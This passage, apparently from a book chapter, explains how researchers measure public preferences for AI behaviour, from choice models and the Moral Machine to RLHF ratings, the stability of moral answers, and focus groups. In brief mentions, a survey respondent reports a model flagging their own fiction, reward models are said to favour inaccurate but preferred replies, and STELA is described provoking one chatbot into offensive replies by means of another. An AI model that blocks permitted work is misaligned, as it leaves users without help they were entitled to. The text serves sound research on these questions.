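ln(P(A)/P(B)) = sum of [weight × (A's value − B's value)] over all features,

where P(A) is the probability that a respondent chooses patient A, P(B) is the probability of choosing patient B, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the sum is 0, the two patients are equally likely to be chosen. A positive sum favours A.

Suppose each year of life gained has a weight of 0.1 and each dependant a weight of 0.5. Patient A would gain 20 more years than patient B, but B has two more dependants. A's net advantage is 0.1 × 20 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the odds in favour of A are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. That gives A a 73% chance of being chosen.

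The statistician works backward from the choices to the weights. Suppose two patients are alike except that one would gain ten more years of life. If 73 of 100 respondents choose that patient, ln(73/27) is about 1, and dividing by ten years gives the weight of 0.1 per year. In real data, the patients in each pair differ in many features at once, so a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

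The weights have an advantage over ratings because they imply a rate of exchange. In this example one dependant counts as much as five years of life. The hospital's staff or its patients can judge whether that rate seems right, and they might well object. The model assumes that every dependant adds the same amount, so a fifth child counts as much as the first. Statisticians can relax that assumption if they have more answers.

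The 73% could also have two explanations. Perhaps every respondent found the case difficult and leaned slightly towards A. Or perhaps 73% of them would always choose A and 27% would always choose B, because they disagree about whether having children should give anyone a better claim to a kidney. The hospital might treat the first as a close call and the second as a moral dispute. Researchers need several choices from each person to tell which explanation is right.

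The model also doesn't determine what the tool should do with a score of 1. The tool could give the kidney to the patient with the higher score. A would then get it every time, even though more than a quarter of respondents would have chosen B. The tool could also hold a lottery with the same odds as the respondents' choices.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known use of pairwise comparison for AI is the Moral Machine. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) wanted to measure nine preferences at once and compare them across countries. An ordinary survey could not have done this at a reasonable cost, because the nine features combine into millions of possible cases, so they built a game they hoped would spread. It went online in June 2016, was eventually available in ten languages, and collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

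Players saw two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other it swerved and killed a different group. Players clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters from a cast of 20, which included babies, pregnant women, doctors, criminals and pets.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. The software generated one entirely at random. The other 12 tested six features, with two dilemmas each for species, number, age, sex, physical fitness and social status. In every dilemma, the software also randomly varied whether the car would have to swerve to save a given group, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

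For each feature, the researchers calculated how much more likely players were to spare characters who had it than characters who had its opposite, averaged over everything else in the scenes. For age the difference was 0.49, which corresponds to sparing the young about three times in four when a dilemma simply sets young people against old people. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preferences for saving pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were so weak that the researchers thought they didn't matter much for policy.

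Almost half a million players also answered questions about themselves. The strength of these preferences differed between men and women, rich and poor, and religious and secular players, but none of these groups reversed any of them. Differences between countries were larger. The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three clusters, which they named Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster, made up largely of Latin American countries and countries with French influence, had a stronger preference for the young and for women, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

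Some of these differences correlate with social conditions. Players from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally. Players from countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status. An engineer who programmed cars to follow the second preference would extend that inequality to how cars treat people on the road.

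The game also left out the uncertainty of a real crash, since every dilemma specified who was a child and who would die. A real car might have to compare a 30% chance of injuring one person with a 10% chance of killing another, and the choices in the game don't show how people would weigh such risks.

Researchers differ on how to use such data. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* presents converting Moral Machine choices into comparative costs as a first step towards a model that can make these decisions ethically. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares text surveys with virtual reality, is more cautious. It says that forced-choice studies can show where moral intuitions conflict with theories or regulations, but are not meant as a blueprint for cars.

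### An option to treat people equally

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that the game's format had produced some of its results, because a player who believed that a car should ignore sex still had to let either the man or the woman die. To find out what such people would say if they weren't forced to choose, they surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, randomly giving each person one of two questionnaires.

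Both questionnaires covered eight features, one at a time. The first made respondents choose, for instance, whether cars should kill children to save elderly people or the reverse. Its results closely matched the Moral Machine's, which suggests that the simpler questions and different respondents had not changed them much. The second questionnaire added a third answer, to treat the lives of both groups equally.

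When respondents had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When equal treatment was offered as a third answer, 97.9% chose it. About 80% chose equal treatment between children and elderly people. The number of lives was the only feature for which equal treatment wasn't the most common answer.

In a separate survey, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One considered only the situation, such as how many people were in danger, and the other also considered personal features such as age and status. Nearly 90% preferred the car that ignored personal features. Bigman and Gray add that if the game had made players choose between Black and white characters, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

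In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), the Moral Machine team pointed out that the first two answers contained the word "kill" and the third did not. It would be just as accurate to describe the third option as letting the car kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, and fewer people would probably choose it then. Bigman and Gray had tried a version closer to this, in which the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For half of the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 points lower than before.

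The wording may not have caused all of that drop. The first survey used British and American samples that roughly matched their populations in age, sex and ethnicity, while the second used American volunteers from a different website. In the second survey, 92.6% still chose the equality answer for sex and 84.7% for social status. The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law.

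The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from sliders that let players choose equality. After their 13 decisions, players could set a slider for each feature, and the midpoint meant that the feature should make no difference. Among 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common setting for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age. The settings for status conflicted with players' decisions in the game, which had favoured characters of higher rank. The team took this as a sign that people may have a bias they would not want a car to act on.

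However, these players had just spent a session choosing between young and old, and each slider started at an estimate of the player's preference based on those choices, both of which could have moved the settings away from the midpoint. The two sides therefore agree fairly well about sex, fitness and status, where people want equal treatment if they can ask for it. They remain far apart about age, which is the subject of the disputed German rule. Awad and colleagues allow that the two methods may be bringing out different parts of preferences that are not yet settled or even consistent.

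Factors other than wording can also change such answers. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports, from seven studies, that people's decisions depended on the perspective they took in the dilemma and on whether they decided intuitively or after deliberation.

The hospital could avoid part of this problem by first asking which characteristics the tool may consider at all, then running the choice experiment with only those. If it started with an experiment that showed pairs of patients of different ages, it would get a weight for age even from people who think age should have no weight. The first question needs careful wording, because "treat everyone equally" sounds good but does not decide who gets the kidney. The hospital would have to tell respondents what would decide who gets it instead, such as time on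 the waiting list.

### Choosing replies and writing instructions

Companies that train language models also rely on pairwise comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI later asked members of the public to rank replies as a check on its written rules.

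This format lets respondents judge a system's actual behaviour instead of imagining what a "helpful" reply would look like. But a click doesn't record why a person chose a reply or how strongly they preferred it. The reward model receives the same click from someone who chose a reply because it was accurate, someone who chose it because it was friendly, and someone who personally disliked it but thought it was the better answer for the public.

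An open-ended question lets people state their reasons. PRISM is a dataset of survey answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, along with their conversations with language models. The survey asked them to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, whatever the task, and to describe in two to five sentences what they did and did not want to see. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the answers into categories of values.

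Truthfulness was by far the most common request, made by 49% of respondents. About 23% asked for some form of kindness or friendliness, 22% each for usefulness and politeness, 21% for protection from harm, and 19% for replies that were easy to understand. The most common objection, from 18%, was to a model that is biased or tries to influence its users' opinions.

Respondents meant different things by truth. Most used only words such as "factual" or "accurate". Of those who explained further, some wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned science or peer review. Still others wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, and objected to censorship. These requests conflict on questions such as whether a vaccine is safe, because a reply that follows the expert consensus may look like censorship to a person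 who wanted unpopular views. One PRISM participant who asked about COVID vaccines considered the factually correct replies propaganda.

People disagreed more openly about how human a model should seem. Of the 15% who raised the subject, 57% wanted human-like behaviour, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. One person asked for an illusion of empathy even though AI has no feelings, while another found human-like AI "very creepy". Guardrails, the safety limits that developers put on a model's replies, came up in 11% of answers. About 65% of those who mentioned them wanted them and 23% opposed them. One person with mixed feelings complained that a model had flagged their own fiction.

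Many requests came with conditions. People wrote that a model should not sound human "unless otherwise asked", or that it should adapt its content to the user's age. Developers could use such conditions almost unchanged. Respondents can't express them by choosing between two replies, because they see only one situation at a time.

But open-ended questions have their own problems. Answers averaged 40 words, and the median respondent finished the whole survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes, so people mostly wrote what came to mind first. Only 2% asked for privacy, but the other 98% may still mind a chatbot repeating their secrets, since they may have forgotten to mention privacy or taken it for granted.

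The wording of the question also influenced some of the answers. The question gave professional assistance and storytelling as examples of situations where a model might behave differently, and respondents who wanted behaviour to vary by situation often named those two.

Someone also has to decide what each answer means. When two people independently sorted a tenth of the answers, their agreement was 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed, for example, on what counted as asking for helpfulness or friendship. Other readers could therefore have produced somewhat different percentages from the same answers.

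### Letting respondents add to the questionnaire

A wiki survey combines voting with open-ended answers. The organisers start with a list of statements, respondents vote on them, and anyone can add a statement for later respondents to vote on. In ratings and choice experiments, people can only judge what the designers thought to include, and a wiki survey reduces this problem.

In *AI Risk Prioritization*, the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, describes a survey to which it invited 1,000 Americans in June 2023. Their demographic make-up resembled the country's. Over two weeks, participants ranked and submitted endings to a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public". OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond to them.

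The highest-ranked statement was about not relying too much on AI systems that neither the public nor researchers fully understand. Statements about oversight, understanding and governance ranked highest overall, and worries about overbearing regulation ranked lowest. Participants considered misuse, including misinformation and hate speech, the most important category of risk, but they ranked good governance above any single risk. Six of them later discussed their concerns with OpenAI at a round table, including the fear that overreliance could weaken people's critical thinking.

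The opening words of the sentence participants were asked to complete probably helped statements about oversight rank higher. Someone finishing a sentence about making AI safe is unlikely to write that regulation might delay a cancer drug, and other participants may not think such a statement fits. A sentence about making AI useful to the public could have produced a different ranking from the same 1,000 people. Respondents to a wiki survey can add their own answers, but the organisers still choose the question.

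The top statement also needs to be made much more specific before it can guide a model. A developer could respond to the fear of overreliance by having a chatbot admit when it is uncertain or encourage students to try a problem before it shows them the solution. A student with an hour left before a deadline might not want to try the problem first. The survey gives the developer a reason to study overreliance, and the project recommended that companies develop tests for it, but participants did not rank the possible remedies.

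### Approving of a car and buying one

All these formats record what people say, and people may act differently. Bonnefon and colleagues found a version of this problem within the answers themselves. In 2015 they ran six online surveys of Americans and paid each participant 25 cents. In the first, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), the median answer was 85.

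Respondents were much less keen to own such a car. In another of the surveys, people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. These respondents still considered the sacrifice moral, on average. In a third survey, people rated the car that would sacrifice its passengers highly as a car for others to have, but significantly lower as one to buy themselves.

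The researchers call this a social dilemma because everyone might be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer has a reason to want a car that protects its passengers. Governments often solve such problems by making the same rule for everybody, but respondents did not like that solution either. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, a rule that puts people off buying them could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

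However, these answers are about buying, and nobody in the surveys bought a car. Respondents can say they would not buy something as easily as they can say they approve of it. Bonnefon and colleagues also warned that they had recorded opinion at the very beginning of a public debate, and that it might change.

The question about morality asks people to judge as citizens, while the question about buying asks them to choose as customers, with their own family in the car. The answer about buying isn't obviously the more honest one. A regulator has good reason to care about the moral answer, although the buying answer helps predict what will happen if the regulator acts on it. The designer similarly had to decide which record to follow for Baum's environmentalist who drives fast.

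With chatbots, developers can observe real choices, because people choose between actual replies, but these choices don't always reveal what people value either. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 in which the model had made factual claims. Nine of those contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. Users often did not notice the errors, which explains how this can happen even in a group whose most frequent request was for the truth, though two cases are too few to show how common it is. A reward model trained on their choices would still learn to favour the inaccurate replies.

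## Whether people give the same answer twice

A developer who turns a poll into a rule assumes that the respondents would answer much the same way next week. If many of them wouldn't, the rule depends partly on the day the pollsters called. Most surveys can't test this because they ask each person each question only once. Political scientists began testing it in the 1950s by interviewing the same people repeatedly, and AI researchers have recently tested it by repeatedly asking the same people to choose between kidney patients.

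### Opinions that move between interviews

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Converse reported on Americans who answered the same policy questions several times over four years, usually almost two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse had no repeated interviews with politicians, but estimated from votes in Congress that about 18 in 20 members would have kept their position.

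Answers were more stable on some subjects than on others. Those about school desegregation and fair treatment of Black Americans in employment were among the most stable, followed closely by those about guaranteed jobs. Answers about foreign aid changed more. The least stable answers were about whether government or private business should handle matters such as housing and utilities. Converse suspected that many people thought about that question only when an interviewer asked it, so their answers were non-attitudes. If the same pattern holds for AI, people's answers about losing a job to a machine should be more stable than their answers about how a chatbot should describe a dispute between experts.

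The figure of 13 in 20 has more than one possible explanation. Perhaps 6 in 20 people had a settled opinion and the other 14 picked one of the two answers at random. Half of those 14 would give the same answer twice by chance, which gives 6 + 7 = 13. Or perhaps everybody had a settled opinion but misreported it about 23% of the time, because they misheard the question or found it vague. The chance of the same answer twice would then be 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, which is also 13 in 20.

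A developer would want to know which explanation is right. If most people have no opinion, the developer can learn little from the poll. If they have opinions but the questions measure them badly, better questions would help.

Christopher Achen argued for the second explanation in 1975. He reanalysed the interviews with a method that allows for measurement error and concluded that voters' opinions were much more stable than their answers. He blamed vague questions more than voters for the inconsistency.

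This suggests a remedy, which is to ask several questions on the same subject and average the answers. Suppose that people's opinions do not change, and that answers to a single question correlate at 0.4 between two interviews. If each question has its own independent errors, the average of k similar questions will correlate at

0.4k / (1 + 0.4(k − 1)).

With ten questions this comes to about 0.87. In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder tested the idea on American surveys and found that averaging the answers to many questions removed much of the apparent instability.

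Averaging answers to several questions works best for broad attitudes, such as whether someone wants the government to do more about poverty, but developers often need an answer about one kind of situation. Ten questions about honesty could reliably show that a woman values it highly. They would not show whether she wants a chatbot to tell a frightened patient the odds of survival before he asks. A developer could ask her about ten versions of that case, but would then need a separate questionnaire for every such case.

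### Answers from the top of the head

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed an explanation between these two. They assumed that most people are internally conflicted about most political issues and answer from whatever ideas come to mind first. Such people have relevant beliefs, but no single finished opinion that matches the question.

Suppose a man has ten thoughts about whether a chatbot should advise people on their medication. Seven favour it, such as the thought that doctors are hard to reach, and three oppose it. If he answers from the first thought that occurs to him, he will say yes 70% of the time. His answers in two interviews will match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, even though none of his thoughts have changed. If he instead recalls three of the ten thoughts in each interview and follows the majority, the chance of a match rises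 to about 70%.

The theory also explains why small changes in wording can matter. A question that mentions side effects will probably bring one of the man's three objections to mind. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, used a 1989 pilot survey to test whether questions that supply some of the arguments produce steadier answers, as the theory might suggest, and found only modest support for this. In two of the four areas he studied, presenting an issue differently did change how many people supported a policy.

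If this account is right, a developer learns little about the man by asking him once, but may still learn which considerations are common by asking a thousand people. The account also gives a reason to let people think longer before they answer, as discussion organisers do.

Some opinions are much firmer than this. Kinder (2006) argues in *Belief systems today* that researchers should pay at least as much attention to attitudes people hold with conviction as to non-attitudes. Experiments with kidney patients have since shown that the same person can have both.

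### The same patients in ten sessions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked paid online volunteers to decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up in every session. The software changed which patient was on the left and the order of their characteristics, to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

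The researchers measured how consistent each person was on each repeated pair:

response stability = times the person chose his or her more frequent choice / times the person saw the pair.

Somebody who chose the same patient in 8 out of 10 showings would have a stability of 80%. The lowest possible value is 50%, but a person who answered at random would usually score higher, because one patient would be chosen slightly more often by chance. Over 20 showings, random answers would average about 59%.

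The researchers ran two studies and analysed 19 people in the first and 52 in the second, leaving out those who had answered fewer than half of the questions. In Study Two each repeated pair appeared twice per session. Three of the pairs were meant to be easy and three to divide people:

| Pair in Study Two | Share of choices for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
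| Easy, first | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy, second | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy, third | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Contested, first | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested, second | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested, third | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People were therefore very consistent where almost everyone agreed, and changed their answer about one time in seven or eight where they disagreed with each other. Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. In the smaller first study, the pairs meant to divide people had a stability of 90 to 95%, but only one of them divided people as much as the researchers had intended.

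Stability of 86% means that a person who favors patient A chooses that patient 86% of the time, and so gives matching answers on two occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76). The 76% is comparable to Converse's 65%, though his respondents waited nearly two years between interviews, while the kidney study took two weeks.

The repeated answers also suggest that most people leaned towards one patient without being certain. On the second contested pair, 15 people always chose the same patient, another 15 did so at least 90% of the time but not always, and 10 did so between 80% and 90% of the time. Only eight did so less than 70% of the time. If some people had firm opinions and the rest chose at random, the results would instead cluster at 100% and around 59%.

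Carelessness does not explain the changes well. In Study Two, people were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. On the contested pairs, they took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on the second pair, compared with 9.1 for their other answers. The amount of information doesn't explain much either, since one of the easy pairs differed in five characteristics, as all the contested pairs did.

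The best explanation was that some decisions were close. The researchers used the choice model described earlier to estimate, from all of a person's choices, how much weight that person gave to each characteristic, and then scored the patients. People switched more often when the two patients' scores were closer. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this makes close cases difficult to use. Close cases show the most about someone's priorities, because any sensible set of priorities leads to the same answer in an easy case, but a single answer to a close case is also the least reliable.

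Switching answers is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving might choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday without any change in principles. The choice would still matter to the patients, and the hospital would have to decide whether an even balance of opinion justifies a lottery.

The researchers also checked whether people's priorities shifted as a whole. They trained a separate statistical model on each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for millions of possible pairs. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of the pairs, only slightly more than the roughly 73% for models of two different people.

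That comparison exaggerates the instability, because 60 choices are too few to train a very accurate model. To measure this effect, the researchers invented respondents who always followed one fixed rule. Models of the same invented respondent agreed only 89% of the time. Changes in the real people's choices therefore account for about 9 of the 20 points of disagreement.

### A larger test with 404 people

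Several of the same researchers repeated the experiment with more people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) described patients by eight characteristics, including child dependants, past drinking and violent crimes. Each session again had 60 pairs, with six pairs repeated in every session and twice within it. The researchers used the same formula for response stability, although a sentence in the paper describes it the wrong way round, as the share of answers that differ from the usual one.

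Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404. People who return to a survey may be more conscientious than those who drop out, so the public's answers could be less stable.

On average, these people changed their answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when one patient had the advantage on seven characteristics and the other on only one. They changed their answers more often when the advantages were evenly divided, when their own priorities made the decision close, and when they took many characteristics into account. Answers also matched less well when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

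The researchers grouped people by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and by how well the models of their different sessions agreed. The 147 people who scored well on both measures had fairly simple priorities at the start and relied increasingly on their most important characteristic. The 153 who scored poorly on both used the most characteristics and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. Another 55 people often changed their answers to the repeated pairs, although their overall priorities stayed about the same.

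Programs predicted choices less accurately for people who were unstable on both measures. When the researchers trained a separate small neural network on each person's choices and tested it on that person's other choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for these people than for the most stable group. The difference was only 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, but that model made more errors than the individual networks for every group.

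Part of the gap is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer 20% of the time for no discernible reason, even a perfect model of the usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. But predictions for the people with the least stable answers also tended to get worse on later choices. This happened with models trained on three of the four sessions the researchers tried, which suggests that some people's priorities were changing over time.

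Giving more weight to consistent people would favour simple rules, because the most consistent people relied on few characteristics. A man who looks only at years of life gained can be perfectly consistent. A woman who also considers children, waiting time and the risk of rejection has more close decisions to make, but the hospital would have no reason to think the man's view was better.

### Ratings of chatbots and harmful requests

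The kidney studies asked people about life and death. Much of the feedback that companies use to train language models concerns ordinary exchanges, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have spent too little time asking whether this feedback reflects real preferences. They divide answers into four types:

- non-attitudes, where the rater has no preference but has to answer;
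- constructed preferences, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so that another wording or occasion may produce a different answer;
- measurement artefacts, such as a high rating from someone who misunderstood the task or didn't read the reply;
- genuine preferences, which may still be more or less settled.

Psychologists have long studied constructed preferences. People may choose one option over another and then rate the other higher, or react differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate. Such answers still provide some information, because they reveal a consideration that matters to people when they think of it.

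Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing whether people give the same answer at different times and when the question is reworded or the options are reordered, and whether their answers to related questions are consistent with each other. These tests can miss differences in how people understand a question. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean kind, both can give consistent answers while answering different questions.

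They tried two of the tests on existing data. In PRISM, the collection of survey answers and conversations described earlier, they found 44 cases in which the same person had rated the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and only 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures don't show how common each type is, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also had to judge the reason for each rating. For example, they reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, but the rater may have been reacting to something else in the conversation.

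The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful requests to an AI would be. The researchers chose three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except in wording. About 17% of the time, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

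Three pairs are very few, and one researcher decided which requests were equivalent. In one pair, only the second version asks for "detailed steps" for finding a program's weaknesses, which a careful rater might consider more dangerous. The researchers also ran their own small survey on wording, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave clearly different ratings to equivalent requests.

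The researchers reported that when they removed the less consistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests.

However, the researchers got this result without asking people the same question twice. For each person and each type of harm, they divided the spread of the person's ratings by the spread they would expect from a random selection of that person's ratings, and they called people with a high ratio inconsistent. But two requests about self-harm can differ greatly, since one may come from a worried parent and the other may ask for a method. A rater who scores them very differently may be paying closer attention than one who gives both 100.

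The simulation also drew only five raters for each request. When opinion is nearly even, a different five people can easily produce a different majority, even if each person would give the same answer twice. Some of the labels probably changed because the groups were small.

The less consistent half of the raters considered the requests less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency can push results in one direction instead of cancelling out. Removing the less consistent raters therefore also removes many of the more permissive ones. A company that did this to clean its data would end up with a stricter chatbot, and would have settled a disagreement about values without realizing it. The researchers say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves the trained models.

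Companies couldn't easily screen for these raters in advance, because age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers examined predicted almost none of the differences in consistency. Companies could instead repeat some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5 to 8% of each rater's items repeats, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Pollsters could do much the same by calling some respondents again a week later.

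### When slips change a majority

People sometimes dismiss this kind of instability because errors should cancel out in a large poll. Whether they do depends on who makes them.

Suppose a hospital polls the public on two patients, and 55% of people truly favour patient A, in the sense that they would choose A most of the time. Everyone gives the opposite answer 15% of the time. The poll will then show support for A from the 55% who favour A and answer correctly, plus the B supporters who slip:

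0.55 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.535.

A still wins, with 53.5%, but its lead over B has shrunk from 10 points to 7, because the larger group loses more people to random mistakes than the smaller one does. These mistakes can't turn a majority into a minority unless people give the wrong answer more than half the time.

Now suppose that A's supporters slip 20% of the time and B's supporters only 5%. Support for A becomes

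0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.4625.

The poll shows 46.25% for A, so the hospital would give the kidney to B even though most people favour A.

One-sided errors could easily happen in practice. Suppose A has small children and B would gain more years of life. Tired respondents may look only at the years, which are easy to compare. A's supporters will then sometimes choose B by mistake, but B's supporters will rarely choose A. Shuffling the order of the patients, as the kidney researchers did, prevents errors caused by a patient's position on the screen, but not this kind.

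The two kinds of error call for different remedies. A larger sample helps with random slips. With no slips, the hospital would need about 384 respondents for the margin of error to be as small as A's 5 points above half. With 15% slips, A is only 3.5 points above half, and the hospital would need about 784. If the hospital has repeated the question and knows the slip rate, it can also calculate the true share:

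(0.535 − 0.15) / (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 0.55.

When slips are one-sided, a larger sample only makes the hospital more confident in the wrong answer. To detect the problem, the hospital would have to repeat the question and work out separately how often each side's supporters slip.

In the second contested pair in Boerstler and colleagues' study, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants, had waited three years and could work longer hours afterwards. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time, but they departed from their usual answer 13.6% of the time. The researchers say this much instability makes it hard to be certain that A is the more popular choice.

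Here too, the effect of the instability depends on which side slipped more often. If both sides slipped equally often, the true share for A was about 54%, so the poll understated A's lead. But if A's supporters slipped 10% of the time and B's supporters 17%, only about 49% truly favoured A, and the poll put the wrong side ahead. With only 52 people, ordinary sampling error could also have reversed the result.

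### Reconsideration or noise

So far a changed answer has counted as an error, but people also change their answers because they have reconsidered. Keswani and colleagues ask whether, when someone's moral view changes, a machine should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination of the two, or neither.

Response stability can't distinguish a change of mind from indecision, because it ignores the order of the answers. Suppose one person chooses patient A in the first six sessions and patient B in the last four. Another also chooses A six times and B four times, but goes back and forth. Both have a stability of 60%, although the first seems to have changed his mind and the second seems undecided. Averaging each person's answers makes sense for the second, but it would assign the first a compromise he never held.

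The order of the answers helps, but even a lasting change could happen for a bad reason. Many people in the kidney study relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues see two possible reasons, which could produce the same recorded choices. If the participants grew tired and began to ignore information they considered important, the machine should follow their earlier choices. If they worked out what mattered to them by making many decisions, it should follow the later ones.

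It is also hard to tell why some people continued to weigh many characteristics. They may have needed to see more cases before forming a view. Or they may have thought a decision about a kidney deserved that much attention and accepted that they would sometimes be torn.

Some programs give more weight to recent answers, which suits people who have changed their minds. Others tolerate random errors, which suits people who make mistakes. But Keswani and colleagues conclude that a person's choices alone don't contain enough information to decide which method to use for them.

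They recommend asking people for their reasons. The hospital could show a respondent two conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by and why. If she says she overlooked the patient's children the first time, the later answer is probably the better guide to her view. If she says she rushed the second answer to finish the session, the earlier one probably is. If she can't choose, the hospital can record that she considers the case close, which is more accurate than recording either answer as her view.

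The reasons people give aren't perfect evidence either. People in the kidney study who completed all five sessions also described how they had decided, and the most consistent ones tended to report using more characteristics than their choices suggested. A person who is shown that her answers conflict may also invent a respectable explanation for an answer she gave without much thought. The hospital could check her explanation by showing her new pairs of patients later. If she says the children changed her mind, she should give more weight to children in the new pairs too.

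## What focus groups and organised discussion add

Pollsters who want to know why someone gave an answer usually have to ask afterwards. In a focus group, people spend most of the time giving reasons, and they hear from others who disagree with them. Hearing other views may remind them of things they would have left out, but it may also lead them to say what the group seems to want to hear.

### How a focus group works

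Organisers usually choose people for what they have experienced rather than to match the whole population. Researchers call this purposive sampling. For its kidney tool, the hospital might recruit people on dialysis, parents of small children, living donors and former heavy drinkers. Former heavy drinkers may be a small share of the town, but a rule that counts past drinking against a patient would hurt them most.

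The organisers also decide who sits together. A former drinker may speak more openly among other former drinkers than in front of a woman whose husband died on the waiting list. But if they sat together, each would probably hear objections that people like themselves would not raise. The hospital could hold some separate groups and some mixed ones.

Next, the organisers write a guide for the moderator with the questions and their order. Open questions, such as "What should matter when there aren't enough kidneys?", usually come first. If the moderator begins with "Should past drinking count?", the hospital won't learn whether anybody would have brought up drinking without being prompted. The organisers also include reminders to ask why, and to ask whether anyone sees the matter differently.

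Researchers record and transcribe the discussion, then code the transcript by labelling each passage with its topic. If a man says that his brother waited six years and then saw a kidney go to someone who had been on the list for a month, one researcher might label this "waiting time" and another "distrust of the hospital". So two researchers often code the same transcript separately and then discuss their differences. They then group the labels into themes, such as the idea that a long wait should earn a patient some priority.

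Researchers can keep holding groups until new ones add nothing to the list, a point they call saturation, but the hospital could easily stop too early if it used this test. Suppose 5% of residents hold some view and would voice it. A group of 12 residents chosen at random would miss it 54% of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54), and two such groups would both miss it 29% of the time. Purposive sampling reduces this risk, because a view that is rare in the town may be common among dialysis patients.

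### Rules from four American communities

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used focus groups to write rules for chatbots. Between December 2022 and March 2023, they held eight online groups with 44 Americans from four communities with a history of marginalisation: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians.

The researchers began by showing participants conversations between a user and a chatbot and asking whether the chatbot's replies were appropriate, rather than by asking for principles. To produce these conversations, they had experts list common themes in hateful speech about each community, then used one chatbot to provoke another into offensive replies on those themes. They picked six to ten of the hundreds of results for each session, leaving out replies that were clearly harmless or very offensive, because they expected borderline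 cases to produce more discussion.

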